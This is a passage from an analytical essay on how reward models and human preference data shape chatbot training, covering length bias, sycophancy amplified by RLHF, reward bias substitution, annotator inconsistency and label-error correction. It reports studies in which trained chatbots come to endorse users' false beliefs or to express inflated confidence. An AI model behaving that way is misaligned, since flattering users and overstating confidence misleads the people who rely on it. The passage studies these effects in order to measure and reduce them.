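The answer will probably differ between features. A confident tone is useful to a reader mainly as a sign that a response is right, so a preference for it should disappear when the reader learns that the response is wrong. Warmth can be worth having for its own sake, so a preference for it could survive fact-checking. The experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues gives a partial answer, because people saw each feature with little else to distract them. They still wanted lists, but mostly did not want jargon or vagueness.

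A developer also has to decide whether the reward should predict what a person likes at first sight or what the same person would choose after checking. These are different constructs. For a product that gives medical advice, the second is surely the better target.

### Training a chatbot on a flawed reward

A small bias in a reward can have a large effect once developers use the reward to change a chatbot's behavior. The simplest method is *best-of-N*, in which the chatbot writes *N* drafts and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. The other main method is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the chatbot itself so that high-reward answers become more common. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot. In theory, the best trade-off multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(β*r*) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The variable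 *r* is the answer's reward, and β is larger when the penalty is weaker.

Suppose a chatbot's answers follow a bell curve with an average of 300 words and a standard deviation of 100, and length has nothing to do with quality. The reward in the earlier example adds 0.003 per word, so training raises the average length by β × 0.003 × 100² = 30β words. If β is 1, the average answer grows to 330 words. If β is 10, it doubles to 600. Annotators only mildly preferred longer answers, and would choose one with 300 extra words just 71% of the time, but training pushes every answer toward greater length.

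In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved a general version of this result. Training makes a behavior more common if, among the original chatbot's answers, those that show the behavior tend to have higher values of exp(β*r*). When β is small, this depends on whether those answers have a higher average reward. When β is large, a few answers with extremely high rewards can determine whether the behavior becomes more common.

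They also worked out when annotators' choices would produce a reward for agreeing with a user's false belief. This depends on the average log-odds that the agreeing answer wins, so winning most of the comparisons isn't enough. Suppose it wins 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the false belief is dangerous. It wins 54% of all comparisons, but its log-odds average 0.9 × 0.405 + 0.1 × (−4.595) = −0.09, so the agreeing answers get a slightly lower average reward. A few strong objections can outweigh many mild preferences. Filtering can remove this protection if it discards the pairs on which people object most strongly.

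Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models prefer answers that endorse a user's mistake. For each of a set of factual questions, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the corrections a higher average score on most questions, but favored the endorsements on roughly 30% to 40% of them. As *N* grew, best-of-*N* sampling made agreement with the mistake more frequent on the questions where the endorsements scored higher and less frequent on the rest.

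Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias may be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may share the mistake. If they are right, asking people to rate answers to their own questions would produce more sycophantic chatbots, even though these raters have the advantage of knowing what they wanted.

Developers often respond to a known bias by subtracting it from the reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tried this with length. They trained a small chatbot, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on a leading reward model, and repeated the training with increasing penalties for each word fragment (or *token*) in an answer:

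| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the chatbot expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only that test and answer length would have thought the correction had worked. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or factual accuracy, which shows that the penalty caused the damage.

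Lamparth and colleagues explain this as *reward bias substitution*. In their account, the chatbot could no longer gain reward through length, so training increased its confidence, which the reward model also scored highly. This fits the finding that reward models give hedged answers lower scores. But hedges also add words, so a length penalty would discourage them even if the reward model scored hedged and confident answers equally. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and the chatbot is small by current standards.

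Length can also be tied to sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 answers that eight language models gave to people who had described a personal conflict online and been judged at fault by other readers. Answers that endorsed the person's behavior were on average 124.5 characters shorter than those that did not. A length penalty could therefore favor endorsement, although the chatbot that Lamparth and colleagues trained did not become significantly more or less sycophantic.

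They also proved that no test on a fixed set of answers, even one that includes each answer's true quality, can reliably distinguish a correction that removed a bias from one that overcorrected or introduced a different bias. This is because the trained chatbot writes new answers, which depend on the chatbot the developer started with. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none reported enough to show that a bias had been removed rather than replaced. They recommend measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the trained chatbot's own answers, although this would still miss biases in features that nobody thought to measure.

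### Benchmark scores and fresh human judgments

Developers usually choose a reward model by its score on a benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model gives the highest reward to the right answer out of four. In most categories, only one of the four is right, so guessing would score 25%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, one of the better public models, scores 78.4%.

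*DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model against human choices from Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two chatbots and vote for the better answer. It also tested Arena's own reward model, which was trained on more than five million human comparisons. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Type of question | Pairs | Public Skywork model | Arena's own model |
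|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 57.3% | 73.9% |
| Math | 120 | 70.8% | 87.5% |
| Specialist knowledge | 200 | 65.5% | 71.5% |
| Everyday questions | 376 | 59.6% | 74.2% |
| All (weighted by number of pairs) | 891 | 62% | 75% |

The gap between 78.4% and 62% understates the difference, because a model that picks the right answer out of four has scored it above each of the other three. Excluding one benchmark category with a different scoring rule, the Skywork model must therefore have ranked at least 79% of the benchmark's pairs of right and wrong answers correctly. On everyday questions, it was only moderately better than a coin toss at predicting which answer a person would choose, with a margin of error of about five points.

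Part of the reason is that the benchmark tests whether answers are accurate, safe and on topic. Malik and colleagues deliberately avoided human preferences as too subjective. Many of the benchmark's wrong answers contain errors that a chatbot was told to make, whereas two answers on Arena may both be good. A high benchmark score is therefore decent evidence that a reward model can recognize correct answers, but poor evidence that it measures what people prefer.

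The higher figures for Arena's own model also call for caution. If the human preferences in its training and test data both came from Arena's visitors, any habit those visitors share, such as voting for the longer answer, would raise its accuracy. A fairer comparison would test both models on the preferences of people who use neither Arena nor the Skywork project's guidelines.

Benchmarks predict some practical results. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models and found a correlation of 0.87 between the benchmark score and the quality of best-of-N answers on tests of math, coding and other skills. The score predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Several high-scoring reward models gave poor results when they and the chatbot had different parent models. Rankings of how well reward models predict individual tastes are even less informative so far. In *Personalized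 RewardBench* (2026), rankings from two older benchmarks correlated only 0.03 to 0.14 with practical results, compared with 0.26 to 0.37 for the new benchmark. All these values are multiples of 1/35, as they would be if the researchers had ranked just six models. Six would be too few to establish that the new benchmark is better.

### How far the comparison with face classifiers goes

A reward model and a criminality classifier can fail for the same reason, since each learns whatever predicts its label. A reward model learns to favor long answers if its annotators prefer them, much as a photographer's request to smile affected Wu and Zhang's classifier.

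An annotator's choice is the annotator's own act, so if annotators choose the longer answer 64.6% of the time, that is a fact about those annotators, whether they like length or were in a hurry. A conviction is a court's decision about someone else, so it gives much less direct information about the defendant's disposition, and a mugshot taken after an arrest gives less still. Claims about reward models go wrong later, when developers treat the choices of a few thousand paid people, working under particular instructions, as the preferences of everyone who will use the chatbot.

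Reward models are also much easier to test than claims about criminal faces, since researchers can't change a person's face and wait to see whether he commits a crime. With a reward model, they can rewrite an answer and ask people about the new version the same afternoon. The experiments on jargon and hedging therefore provide far clearer evidence about what changes a reward model's score, and whether people agree, than any study of criminal faces has provided about its own predictions.

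An undetected artifact can do more harm in a reward model than in a face classifier. Developers train chatbots to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, whereas a face classifier has little effect on the faces it will later score.

The directness of annotators' choices is also limited, because each choice shows only what one person picked on one occasion. If that person would pick differently next week, or if annotators understand "helpful" differently, there may be no single preference for the reward model to measure.

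## Whether annotators' choices measure one stable preference

Unstable choices and different readings of a question are separate problems. An annotator who picks at random between two replies to "Hello" has no preference to measure. Two annotators who never change their minds may still disagree because one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean kind. Asking each annotator the same question again would reveal random choices but not different readings.

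### Answers from people without an opinion

A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who holds no opinion on the question. The political scientist Philip Converse described the problem in 1964, after comparing Americans' answers to the same political questions in interviews about two years apart. On a typical question, about 65% of people took the same side both times, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had answered at random. A 65% match would occur if 30% of people had firm opinions and the other 70% answered at random, since half of that 70% would repeat their answer by chance (30% + 35% = 65%).

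Converse found that answers from 1956 predicted those from 1960 about as well as answers from 1958 did. If people had gradually changed their minds, the 1958 answers would have been better predictors. The pattern fits a population in which some people never change and the rest answer at random. The fit was almost perfect for a question about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electric power, on which fewer than 20% of the electorate seemed to have a real opinion. Bad wording could also produce random answers, but people who had shown a spontaneous interest in an issue answered the same questions much more consistently, so a question that is useless for some people can still be reliable for others.

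Annotators have an easier task, because they compare two actual answers instead of judging an abstract policy. But many of them must choose even when they have no preference, and a single choice from each person cannot show whether a preference lies behind it. Suppose answer A beats answer B in 65% of comparisons. At least three very different groups of annotators could produce that result:

| Annotators | A wins | Gap in reward | Same choice when asked twice |
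|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans slightly toward A | 65% | 0.62 | 54.5% |
| 30% always choose A, and 70% choose at random | 65% | 0.62 | 65% |
| 65% always choose A, and 35% always choose B | 65% | 0.62 | 100% |

The Bradley-Terry formula gives the same reward in every row. Researchers can distinguish the groups only by asking people again, and few preference datasets include repeat answers.

### Preferences that depend on the question

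A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews experiments in which equivalent ways of asking produced different preferences. In one, visitors to a Las Vegas casino considered two bets. The safer bet had an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The riskier one had a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when the experimenters asked people the lowest price they would sell each bet for, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one.

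Slovic explains that people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it too little, whereas people who choose between bets focus more on the odds. Skeptical economists repeated the experiments with larger stakes and clearer instructions, and the preference reversals persisted. The reversals disappeared only in market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, conditions that annotators rarely face.

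These reversals mostly go in one direction, so recruiting more people does not average them out. The casino experiment also suggests that a ranking made from ratings may differ from the one people would give if they compared the answers directly. This matters for data collection such as that in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), which asked people to rate answers on a scale, partly because researchers can turn ratings into rankings but not the reverse. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* also asked people in advance which qualities mattered to them in a chatbot. Their answers correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for preferring a particular response, although the topic of the conversation may explain some of the difference.

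Constructed preferences can also be short-lived. Simon (2008) reported experiments in which people's preferences shifted as they worked toward a decision. The shifts had disappeared a week later in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another.

Researchers can estimate how much a preference depends on the format of the question by asking the same respondents about the same options in several formats. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) did this with AI models, using five formats and 15 outcomes, such as shutdown or the loss of memory. Of the variance that distinguished one model's preferences from another's, 87.6% depended on the format. In simulated data with no format effect, the share attributed to format rarely exceeded 36.5%. People may be much more consistent, but the same design would work with annotators.

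### One person's scores for similar items

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test so far of annotators' consistency. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a chatbot with a reward model. The paper argues that developers should find out whether annotators' responses are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them.

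They used two datasets in which the same person had scored several similar items. For PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models. Each person's opening message received up to four answers from different models, and each later message received two answers from the model the person had rated highest. People scored every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a number from 1 to 100 without showing it, and they had no guidelines about what makes an answer good. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to score the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

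Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to measure how similar two texts were, with 1 as the maximum. They counted a conflict whenever one person's scores for two similar items differed by at least 15 points:

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum similarity | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Conflicts | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |

Many of these conflicts are not inconsistencies. In PRISM, the prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 conflicts, but the answers were identical in only 65. In the other conflicts, the person may have thought one answer was better than the other.

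The PluriHarms pairs have a similar problem. That dataset's researchers had a language model write 11 versions, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, of each of 5,692 starting prompts, and kept at most two versions of each. So similar prompts in the final set may be versions the researchers meant to differ in harm. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts and judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of them. In about 106 of the 240 conflicts, the annotator had given the prompt they judged more harmful the higher score, as Ghafouri and colleagues thought a sensible person would.

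The paper's appendix also gives very different figures for PRISM at the same similarity threshold, with 43,933 similar pairs and conflicts in 55% of them. This larger set may include rival answers to the same message. PRISM contains 8,011 conversations, and four answers to each opening message would make six pairs per conversation, or 48,066 in total. People ought to score rival answers differently, so a high rate of conflict among them would not be concerning. The paper's claim that the typical PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of similar pairs fits this larger set much better than the smaller one.

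### Identical answers with different scores

The best evidence of instability in PRISM is a set of 44 conflicts in which one person gave different scores to the same model's identical answer to an identical prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues classified them by their likely cause:

| Classification | Conflicts | Average gap in points | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 36.5 | A friendly reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
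| Constructed preference | 14 | 33.1 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact, such as careless reading | 4 | 31.0 | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 91 and 50 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 22.0 | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

These cases show that large conflicts occur, but not how often. The researchers chose them because the scores conflicted, and do not report how many identical answers received similar scores. Their other counts imply only that at least 7% of identical pairs (44 of at most 591) had conflicting scores.

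The classification is also partly circular. The researchers decided whether a conflict was a non-attitude mainly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about that kind of content. They thought this implausible for greetings and thanks, so they predictably classified all 18 conflicts over such small talk as non-attitudes. Random scores for these replies probably do a chatbot little harm. The other seven non-attitudes concerned factual questions, and none concerned opinions, values or writing tasks. This weakens the paper's larger claim that missing preferences are common in judgments about values.

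It is also unclear whether people gave these scores on separate occasions, as the paper says. After the opening message, PRISM showed two answers from the same model at once, and short answers could easily match word for word. One of the 44 cases is a reply to a thank-you message that mentions advice on investing money. The same wording is unlikely to have come up in two separate conversations. Giving different scores to identical answers on the same screen is still an error, but it may come more from the sliders than from the lack of an opinion. In four of the nine PRISM examples in the paper, one of the scores is exactly 50, although the slider showed no numbers. If the slider started in the middle, some people may have left it there.

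The PluriHarms data allow a test of wording. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that three of the seven pairs made the same request in different words. Across these pairs, 16.7% of people's scores differed by more than 30 points:

| Subject of the two prompts | Average scores | Differences above 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
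| Operating a nuclear reactor dangerously | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

One annotator scored the two reactor prompts 100 and 0. Individual differences canceled out in the averages for the executive and app pairs but not for the reactor pair, so recruiting more annotators of the same kind would not remove the reactor gap. But a single researcher judged the pairs equivalent, and the reactor prompts differ slightly in content. One mentions ignoring alarms, while the other mentions maximizing power output, which may sound less sinister. Annotators also never scored the same prompt twice, so some of the 16.7% could be variation that would have appeared even with identical wording. Three pairs are too few to show how much wording matters in general.

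### Consistent annotators and harsher judgments

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators gave harm scores 13.2 points lower on average. Across annotators, inconsistency and average harm score correlated at −0.65. If less consistent annotators are also more lenient, their errors will not cancel out, and a model trained on everyone's scores will be too permissive.

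However, this analysis measures consistency by comparing an annotator's scores for different prompts on one theme, such as privacy, not repeated scores for the same prompt. For each annotator, the researchers calculated how much the scores within a theme varied and divided this by the average variation in random sets of that person's scores. A low ratio counts as consistent. But a theme can include both mild and severe requests, so an annotator who distinguishes carefully between them may look inconsistent.

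People who score near the top of the scale may also look consistent because they have no room to go higher. Suppose two perfectly consistent annotators rank ten prompts in the same order. The lenient one scores five violent prompts 40, 55, 70, 85 and 100, and five milder prompts on other subjects 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. The strict one gives every prompt 40 points more, up to the limit of 100, so the violent prompts get 80, 95, 100, 100 and 100. On the theme of violence, the lenient annotator's ratio is 0.53 and the strict one's is 0.15. If the milder prompts formed a theme of their own, the lenient annotator would have the lower ratio (0.24, against 0.52). The limit of the scale could therefore explain some of the correlation if most themes are severe. Having people score the same prompts twice would show whether it does.

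The paper's best-known figure is that filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers drew panels of five annotators and checked whether most of each panel scored a prompt as harmful, with 50 as the cutoff. According to the appendix, using only the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. If the test covered all 150 prompts, 17 is 11.3%. The 18.6% may be the two results combined, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. The researchers report no comparison with random halves of the annotators. Random halves would also disagree about some prompts by chance, especially because PluriHarms deliberately includes many borderline cases.

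Other results show that the scores are not mostly noise. Li, Mire and colleagues found that the average human score for a prompt correlated 0.59 with the level of harm targeted when a language model wrote the prompt. Features of the prompts explained 27% of the variance in individual scores, while annotators' traits alone explained only 2%.

Nobody has shown that these inconsistencies damage a trained reward model. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train one, and they call it an open question whether filtering or weighting annotators by consistency would improve the result. A direct test would be to train one reward model on every annotator's choices and another only on the choices of annotators who choose the same way when asked again, then see which better predicts the considered choices of new people.

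### Objections to the argument

Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that existing statistical methods can already handle inconsistency, for example by estimating how reliable each annotator is. They reply that a non-attitude contains no information about values, whereas a constructed preference contains some information that may hold only for one wording, so treating both as noise loses the distinction. They are right, but a more elaborate model could make the distinction if it had suitable data. No model can distinguish the three groups in the table at the start of this section from one choice per person, but the groups differ once people choose again. The dispute is therefore more about which data to collect than about which model to fit.

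Large datasets average out random errors, but not errors that depend on wording or format, as the casino bets show. There is still little evidence that such errors are large in preference data, and the researchers accept that larger studies are needed to establish how common these errors are and what effects they have.

Inattention is a simpler explanation for much of what they found. They reply that conflicts persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with content and wording. But someone can pass a check and then skim the next answer, and attention may also depend on content, since few people will think hard about a greeting. For these 44 cases, inattention explains at least as much as a lack of opinions does.

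The researchers also answer the complaint that consistency checks cost too much. In their example, 10,000 judgments at 50 cents each cost $5,000, and repeating 5% of them adds $250. This reply is convincing because a developer who skips the check saves very little money. They recommend putting at least 20 other items between an item and its repetition so that annotators don't answer from memory.

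Finally, human judgments may matter less as developers train more on tasks with checkable answers, such as math. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this possibility but point out that developers still rely on human judgments to decide what is safe, appropriate or well suited to a particular user.

### When annotators answer different questions

Consistency checks can't detect a failure of measurement invariance, in which the same question works differently for different people. Suppose half of the annotators read "helpful" as informative and the other half read it as warm. One response is one unit more informative, and the other is one unit warmer. Each annotator gives a weight of 2 to the quality they have in mind and ignores the other. By the Bradley-Terry formula, those who read "helpful" as informative choose the more informative response with probability 1 / (1 + e^−2) ≈ 88%, and the others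 choose it 12% of the time. Together they choose it 50% of the time, so the best-fitting reward is the same for both responses, even though every annotator prefers one of them.

If each annotator judged the pair twice, 79% would make the same choice both times, compared with 50% if they were indifferent. A repeat test would therefore show that annotators have preferences, but not that they read the question differently, because annotators who agreed on the meaning of "helpful" but valued information and warmth differently would produce the same results.

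The pooled reward also depends on whom the developer recruits. If 60% of the annotators take "helpful" to mean "informative", the informative response would win 57.6% of comparisons and its reward would be 0.31 higher than the other response's. Training would then push every answer toward more information, even though no annotator had changed their mind.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what a reward model learns in such cases. They call anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not in the model's input *hidden context*, such as the annotator's identity, mood and reading of the instructions. They proved that, with enough comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, standard training ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average chance that an answer beats the others. In the example, both answers have the same Borda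 count. The measure is named after a voting rule and, like many voting rules, reflects little of how strongly people prefer one option to another.

They illustrate this with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US program for low-income students. To put numbers on the example, suppose that mentioning the grant makes an answer 1 unit less useful to each high-income student and 10 units more useful to each low-income student, and that 80% of students are high-income. On average, mentioning the grant adds 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units of usefulness. But if each student chooses the answer that is more useful to them, the answer that mentions the grant loses 80% of comparisons, and the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

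Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking of answers by average usefulness from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Standard training does get the ranking right if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. This assumption is reasonable for ordinary carelessness, but not when annotators interpret "helpful" differently, because different interpretations favor different answers.

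They also tested hidden context with Anthropic's comparisons. Annotators had judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, and the reward model had no information about which standard applied to a pair. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7% of these prompts, compared with 52.4% for a model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons and 25.1% for one trained on both.

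Their own method gives each answer a range of possible rewards instead of one number. They used these ranges to calculate how much of the variation in reward the answers themselves explained. In one version of the method, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined. The drop correctly signaled that something was missing from the model's input, but it couldn't show what, because carelessness, different values and different readings all widen the ranges. Still, when the researchers scored each answer near the bottom of its range, another version gave the harmful answer the higher reward for 13.4% of jailbreaks instead of 32.1%, and was no worse at judging helpfulness.

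### A DIF test for annotators

A test for differential item functioning (DIF) can separate different readings from different values. Suppose 200 people in each of two countries compare an informative answer with a warm one. In Country A, 30% call the warm answer more helpful, and in Country B, 70% do. Researchers could also ask the same people which answer they would rather receive. This question can serve as an anchor, because it measures people's taste without using the disputed word. The researchers would then compare people with the same taste across countries. The table shows how many would call the warm answer more helpful under each explanation:

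| Explanation | Which answer people would rather receive | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different values | Informative | 15 of 150 (10%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Different values | Warm | 45 of 50 (90%) | 135 of 150 (90%) |
| Different readings | Informative | 10 of 100 (10%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Different readings | Warm | 50 of 100 (50%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |

The totals are 60 and 140 under both explanations. If values differ, the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio is 1, because people with the same taste use the word in the same way in both countries. If readings differ, the ratio is 9.

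An adequate test would need several pairs of answers for each criterion. A single choice is an unreliable measure of someone's taste, so people who make the same choice may still have different values, and this difference could be mistaken for differential item functioning (DIF). Averaging over ten or twenty pairs reduces the error. With enough data, researchers can also compare each item's estimated properties between the groups, as in *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026).

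The anchor has to depend on what people value. If one answer is both warmer and more informative, nearly everyone should choose it whatever "helpful" means to them. Such pairs can catch careless annotators but cannot show whether people understand "helpful" differently. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) uses anchors unrelated to the trait, such as questions about optimism. These could show that one group gives higher scores to everything, but not that it understands "helpful" differently. Even the question about which answer people would rather receive could fail as an anchor, for example if people in one country think it rude to reject a warm reply.

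Ghafouri and colleagues recommend DIF tests for annotation but did not run one, and there seems to be no published DIF study of preference annotators from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work tests AI models instead. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) looks for safety prompts that work alike in different languages and uses them as anchors. To check the anchors, the researchers also ranked the prompts with two other DIF methods, but these rankings correlated only 0.36 and 0.24 with the original one. By one of these methods, the anchors had only slightly less DIF than the other prompts (median 0.056 versus 0.063). A study of annotators should therefore check whether its conclusions change with different anchors.

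Researchers would also have to decide which groups to compare. People who read "helpful" as warm may not share a country, an age or a first language. Some methods can find unknown groups, but as *Differential Item Functioning* (2026) explains, they must estimate who belongs to which group and how the items differ at the same time, which is harder. DIF also doesn't show why an item works differently. Interviewing 10 or 20 annotators about what they took "helpful" to mean would be a cheap way to find out.

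Developers need to know which explanation is right because each calls for a different response. If annotators interpret the question differently, developers should rewrite it, for example by asking about accuracy, completeness and tone separately. Training a personalized chatbot on the original answers would be a mistake, because someone who thought "helpful" meant warm would get a warm chatbot even if they wanted an informative one.

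If annotators understand the question but want different things, better wording will not make them agree. Stricter guidelines might produce agreement, but only by telling people to stop expressing their own preferences. The developer has to either offer different answers to different users or decide how to weigh one group's wishes against another's, and better measurement can inform that decision but not settle it.

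## Correcting label error, and when the data cannot do it

Wu and Zhang told their critics that scientific methods can "restore/enhance credence" to statistical results even when the labels contain systematic errors. They are right if researchers know how often the labels are wrong. Solving the label equation for the share of people with the trait gives

p = (P(Y=1) − f) / (s − f)

Epidemiologists call this the *Rogan-Gladen estimator*, after a 1978 paper on medical screening tests. In the earlier example of two groups that offend at the same rate, 4.9% of Group A and 2.45% of Group B had the label. Each group's own error rates lead back to the truth:

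- Group A: (4.9% − 1%) / (40% − 1%) = 10%
- Group B: (2.45% − 0.5%) / (20% − 0.5%) = 10%

Suppose a researcher knows only the average rates across both groups, a detection rate of 30% and a false-label rate of 0.75%. The formula then gives 14.2% for Group A and 5.8% for Group B. The true gap is zero, but the correction widens the gap in the raw labels from 2.45 percentage points to 8.4. Using the same rates for both groups divides the raw gap by s − f, which is less than 1 for any imperfect label, so the correction always widens the gap.

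The same thing happens when developers use one language model as a judge to grade another's answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate. The judge, Mistral Large, led to these estimates of Gemma's advantage:

| Method | Estimate in points | 95% interval |
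|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw grades | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++ | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The judge was much worse at grading Gemma, for which s − f was only 0.094, compared with 0.382 for Qwen. Using separate rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the resulting interval was too wide to use because dividing by 0.094 multiplies errors by almost 11. The last method, PPI++, starts from human grades for a sample of each model's answers and gives the judge's grades little weight when they are poor. It identified the right model but overestimated its lead.

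Fiedler recommends reporting s − f for each model and weakening the claim when the values are low or differ between models. The correction can still mislead when the values look good. On math questions, the judge's quality did not differ significantly between the two models, but applying the same correction to both gave Qwen a clear lead of 8.9 points when the models were practically tied.

### What the formula assumes

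To correct one person's score instead of a group's average, a researcher puts that person's chance of having the label into the formula. This works only if error rates within the group don't depend on people's features. *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) describes this as the most widely used assumption in research on noisy labels. Under this assumption, the corrected score rises in a straight line with the original one, so the correction never changes anyone's rank within the group, even if the original score ranks the wrong people highest.

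If jurors are more willing to convict people who look untrustworthy, convictions violate the assumption that error rates do not depend on the face, which is the classifier's only input. Wu and Zhang would have needed a separate detection rate and false-label rate for each kind of face. Even those rates would not have solved their main problem, because their photographs came from different sources and the formula corrects only wrong labels.

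When a trait is rare, a small error in the estimated false positive rate can also make the formula fail. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a trait, and a label is correctly applied to 90% of them but wrongly applied to 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 people, 90 labels are right and 999 are wrong. If the researcher knows the 1% rate exactly, the formula still works. If an audit puts it at 1.1%, the formula gives a negative number of people with the trait. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports that mention pregnancy or harm to a fetus, avoids this problem by correcting only within the reports found by a first search, about 78% of which were real cases.

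At the other extreme, the label may hardly ever appear. *Catching One in Five* (2026) tested an AI judge that detected only about a fifth of known types of failure in other AI systems' conversations. In the main batch the judge flagged nothing, so reweighting its flags could not show how many failures there were.

### Where error rates come from

Researchers cannot estimate *s* and *f* from the labels alone, so they need other evidence. Victim surveys help them estimate the detection rate for crimes that have victims. But these surveys count incidents rather than offenders, and they do not measure how often the police arrest innocent people.

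Exonerations show that false labels exist. Bowyer and colleagues cite a report that 15% of exonerated people, and 66% of those exonerated of drug crimes, had pleaded guilty. But exonerations include only the mistakes that somebody discovered. They also measure the share of convicted people who are innocent, while the formula requires the share of innocent people who are convicted. These can differ widely. In Group A, 18% of the people with the label were innocent, but only 1% of innocent people had the label.

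In an audit, experts relabel a sample of cases. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) did this after a language model had searched 2,977 UK police incident logs for signs of vulnerability. The model found evidence of substance misuse in 12.8% of incidents. Human review lowered the estimate to 5.0%, with an interval from 3.7% to 6.5%. The review corrected for the model's misreadings, but reviewers could not recover what officers had left out of the logs.

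An audit must also cover the kinds of cases that researchers will apply the correction to. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) deals with the share of views that go to posts that break a platform's rules. If the labeler makes more mistakes on widely seen posts, error rates from an ordinary sample of posts will give the wrong correction for that share.

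Several labels per case can replace an expert if their errors are independent. Two yes-or-no labelers produce four patterns of answers, whose frequencies provide three independent numbers. That is too few to estimate the five unknowns: the share of cases with the trait and two error rates for each labeler. A third labeler brings the totals to seven independent numbers and seven unknowns, which is why earlier research described in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) calls for at least three informative labels per case.

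Arrests, charges and convictions are not independent labels, since each depends on the one before. Ratings from three annotators who all mistake length for quality are not independent either, and a calculation that assumes they are would treat the shared mistake as the truth. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) studies panels of AI raters and concludes that, without independence or outside evidence about the error rates, researchers can obtain only a range of possible values.

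### Training a model on corrected labels

*Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) shows which pairs of outside facts are enough to determine both error rates. If people who lack the trait receive the label at rate *f* and people who have it receive the label at rate *s*, then someone whose chance of having the trait is *p* receives the label with probability *f* + (*s* − *f*)*p*. This is a straight line in *p*, so two known points determine it. People who certainly lack the trait give one point, and people who certainly have it give another. A reliable estimate of the trait's overall frequency, paired with the label's overall frequency, gives a third. A survey of the true crime rate and a group of people known to be innocent would therefore be enough together.

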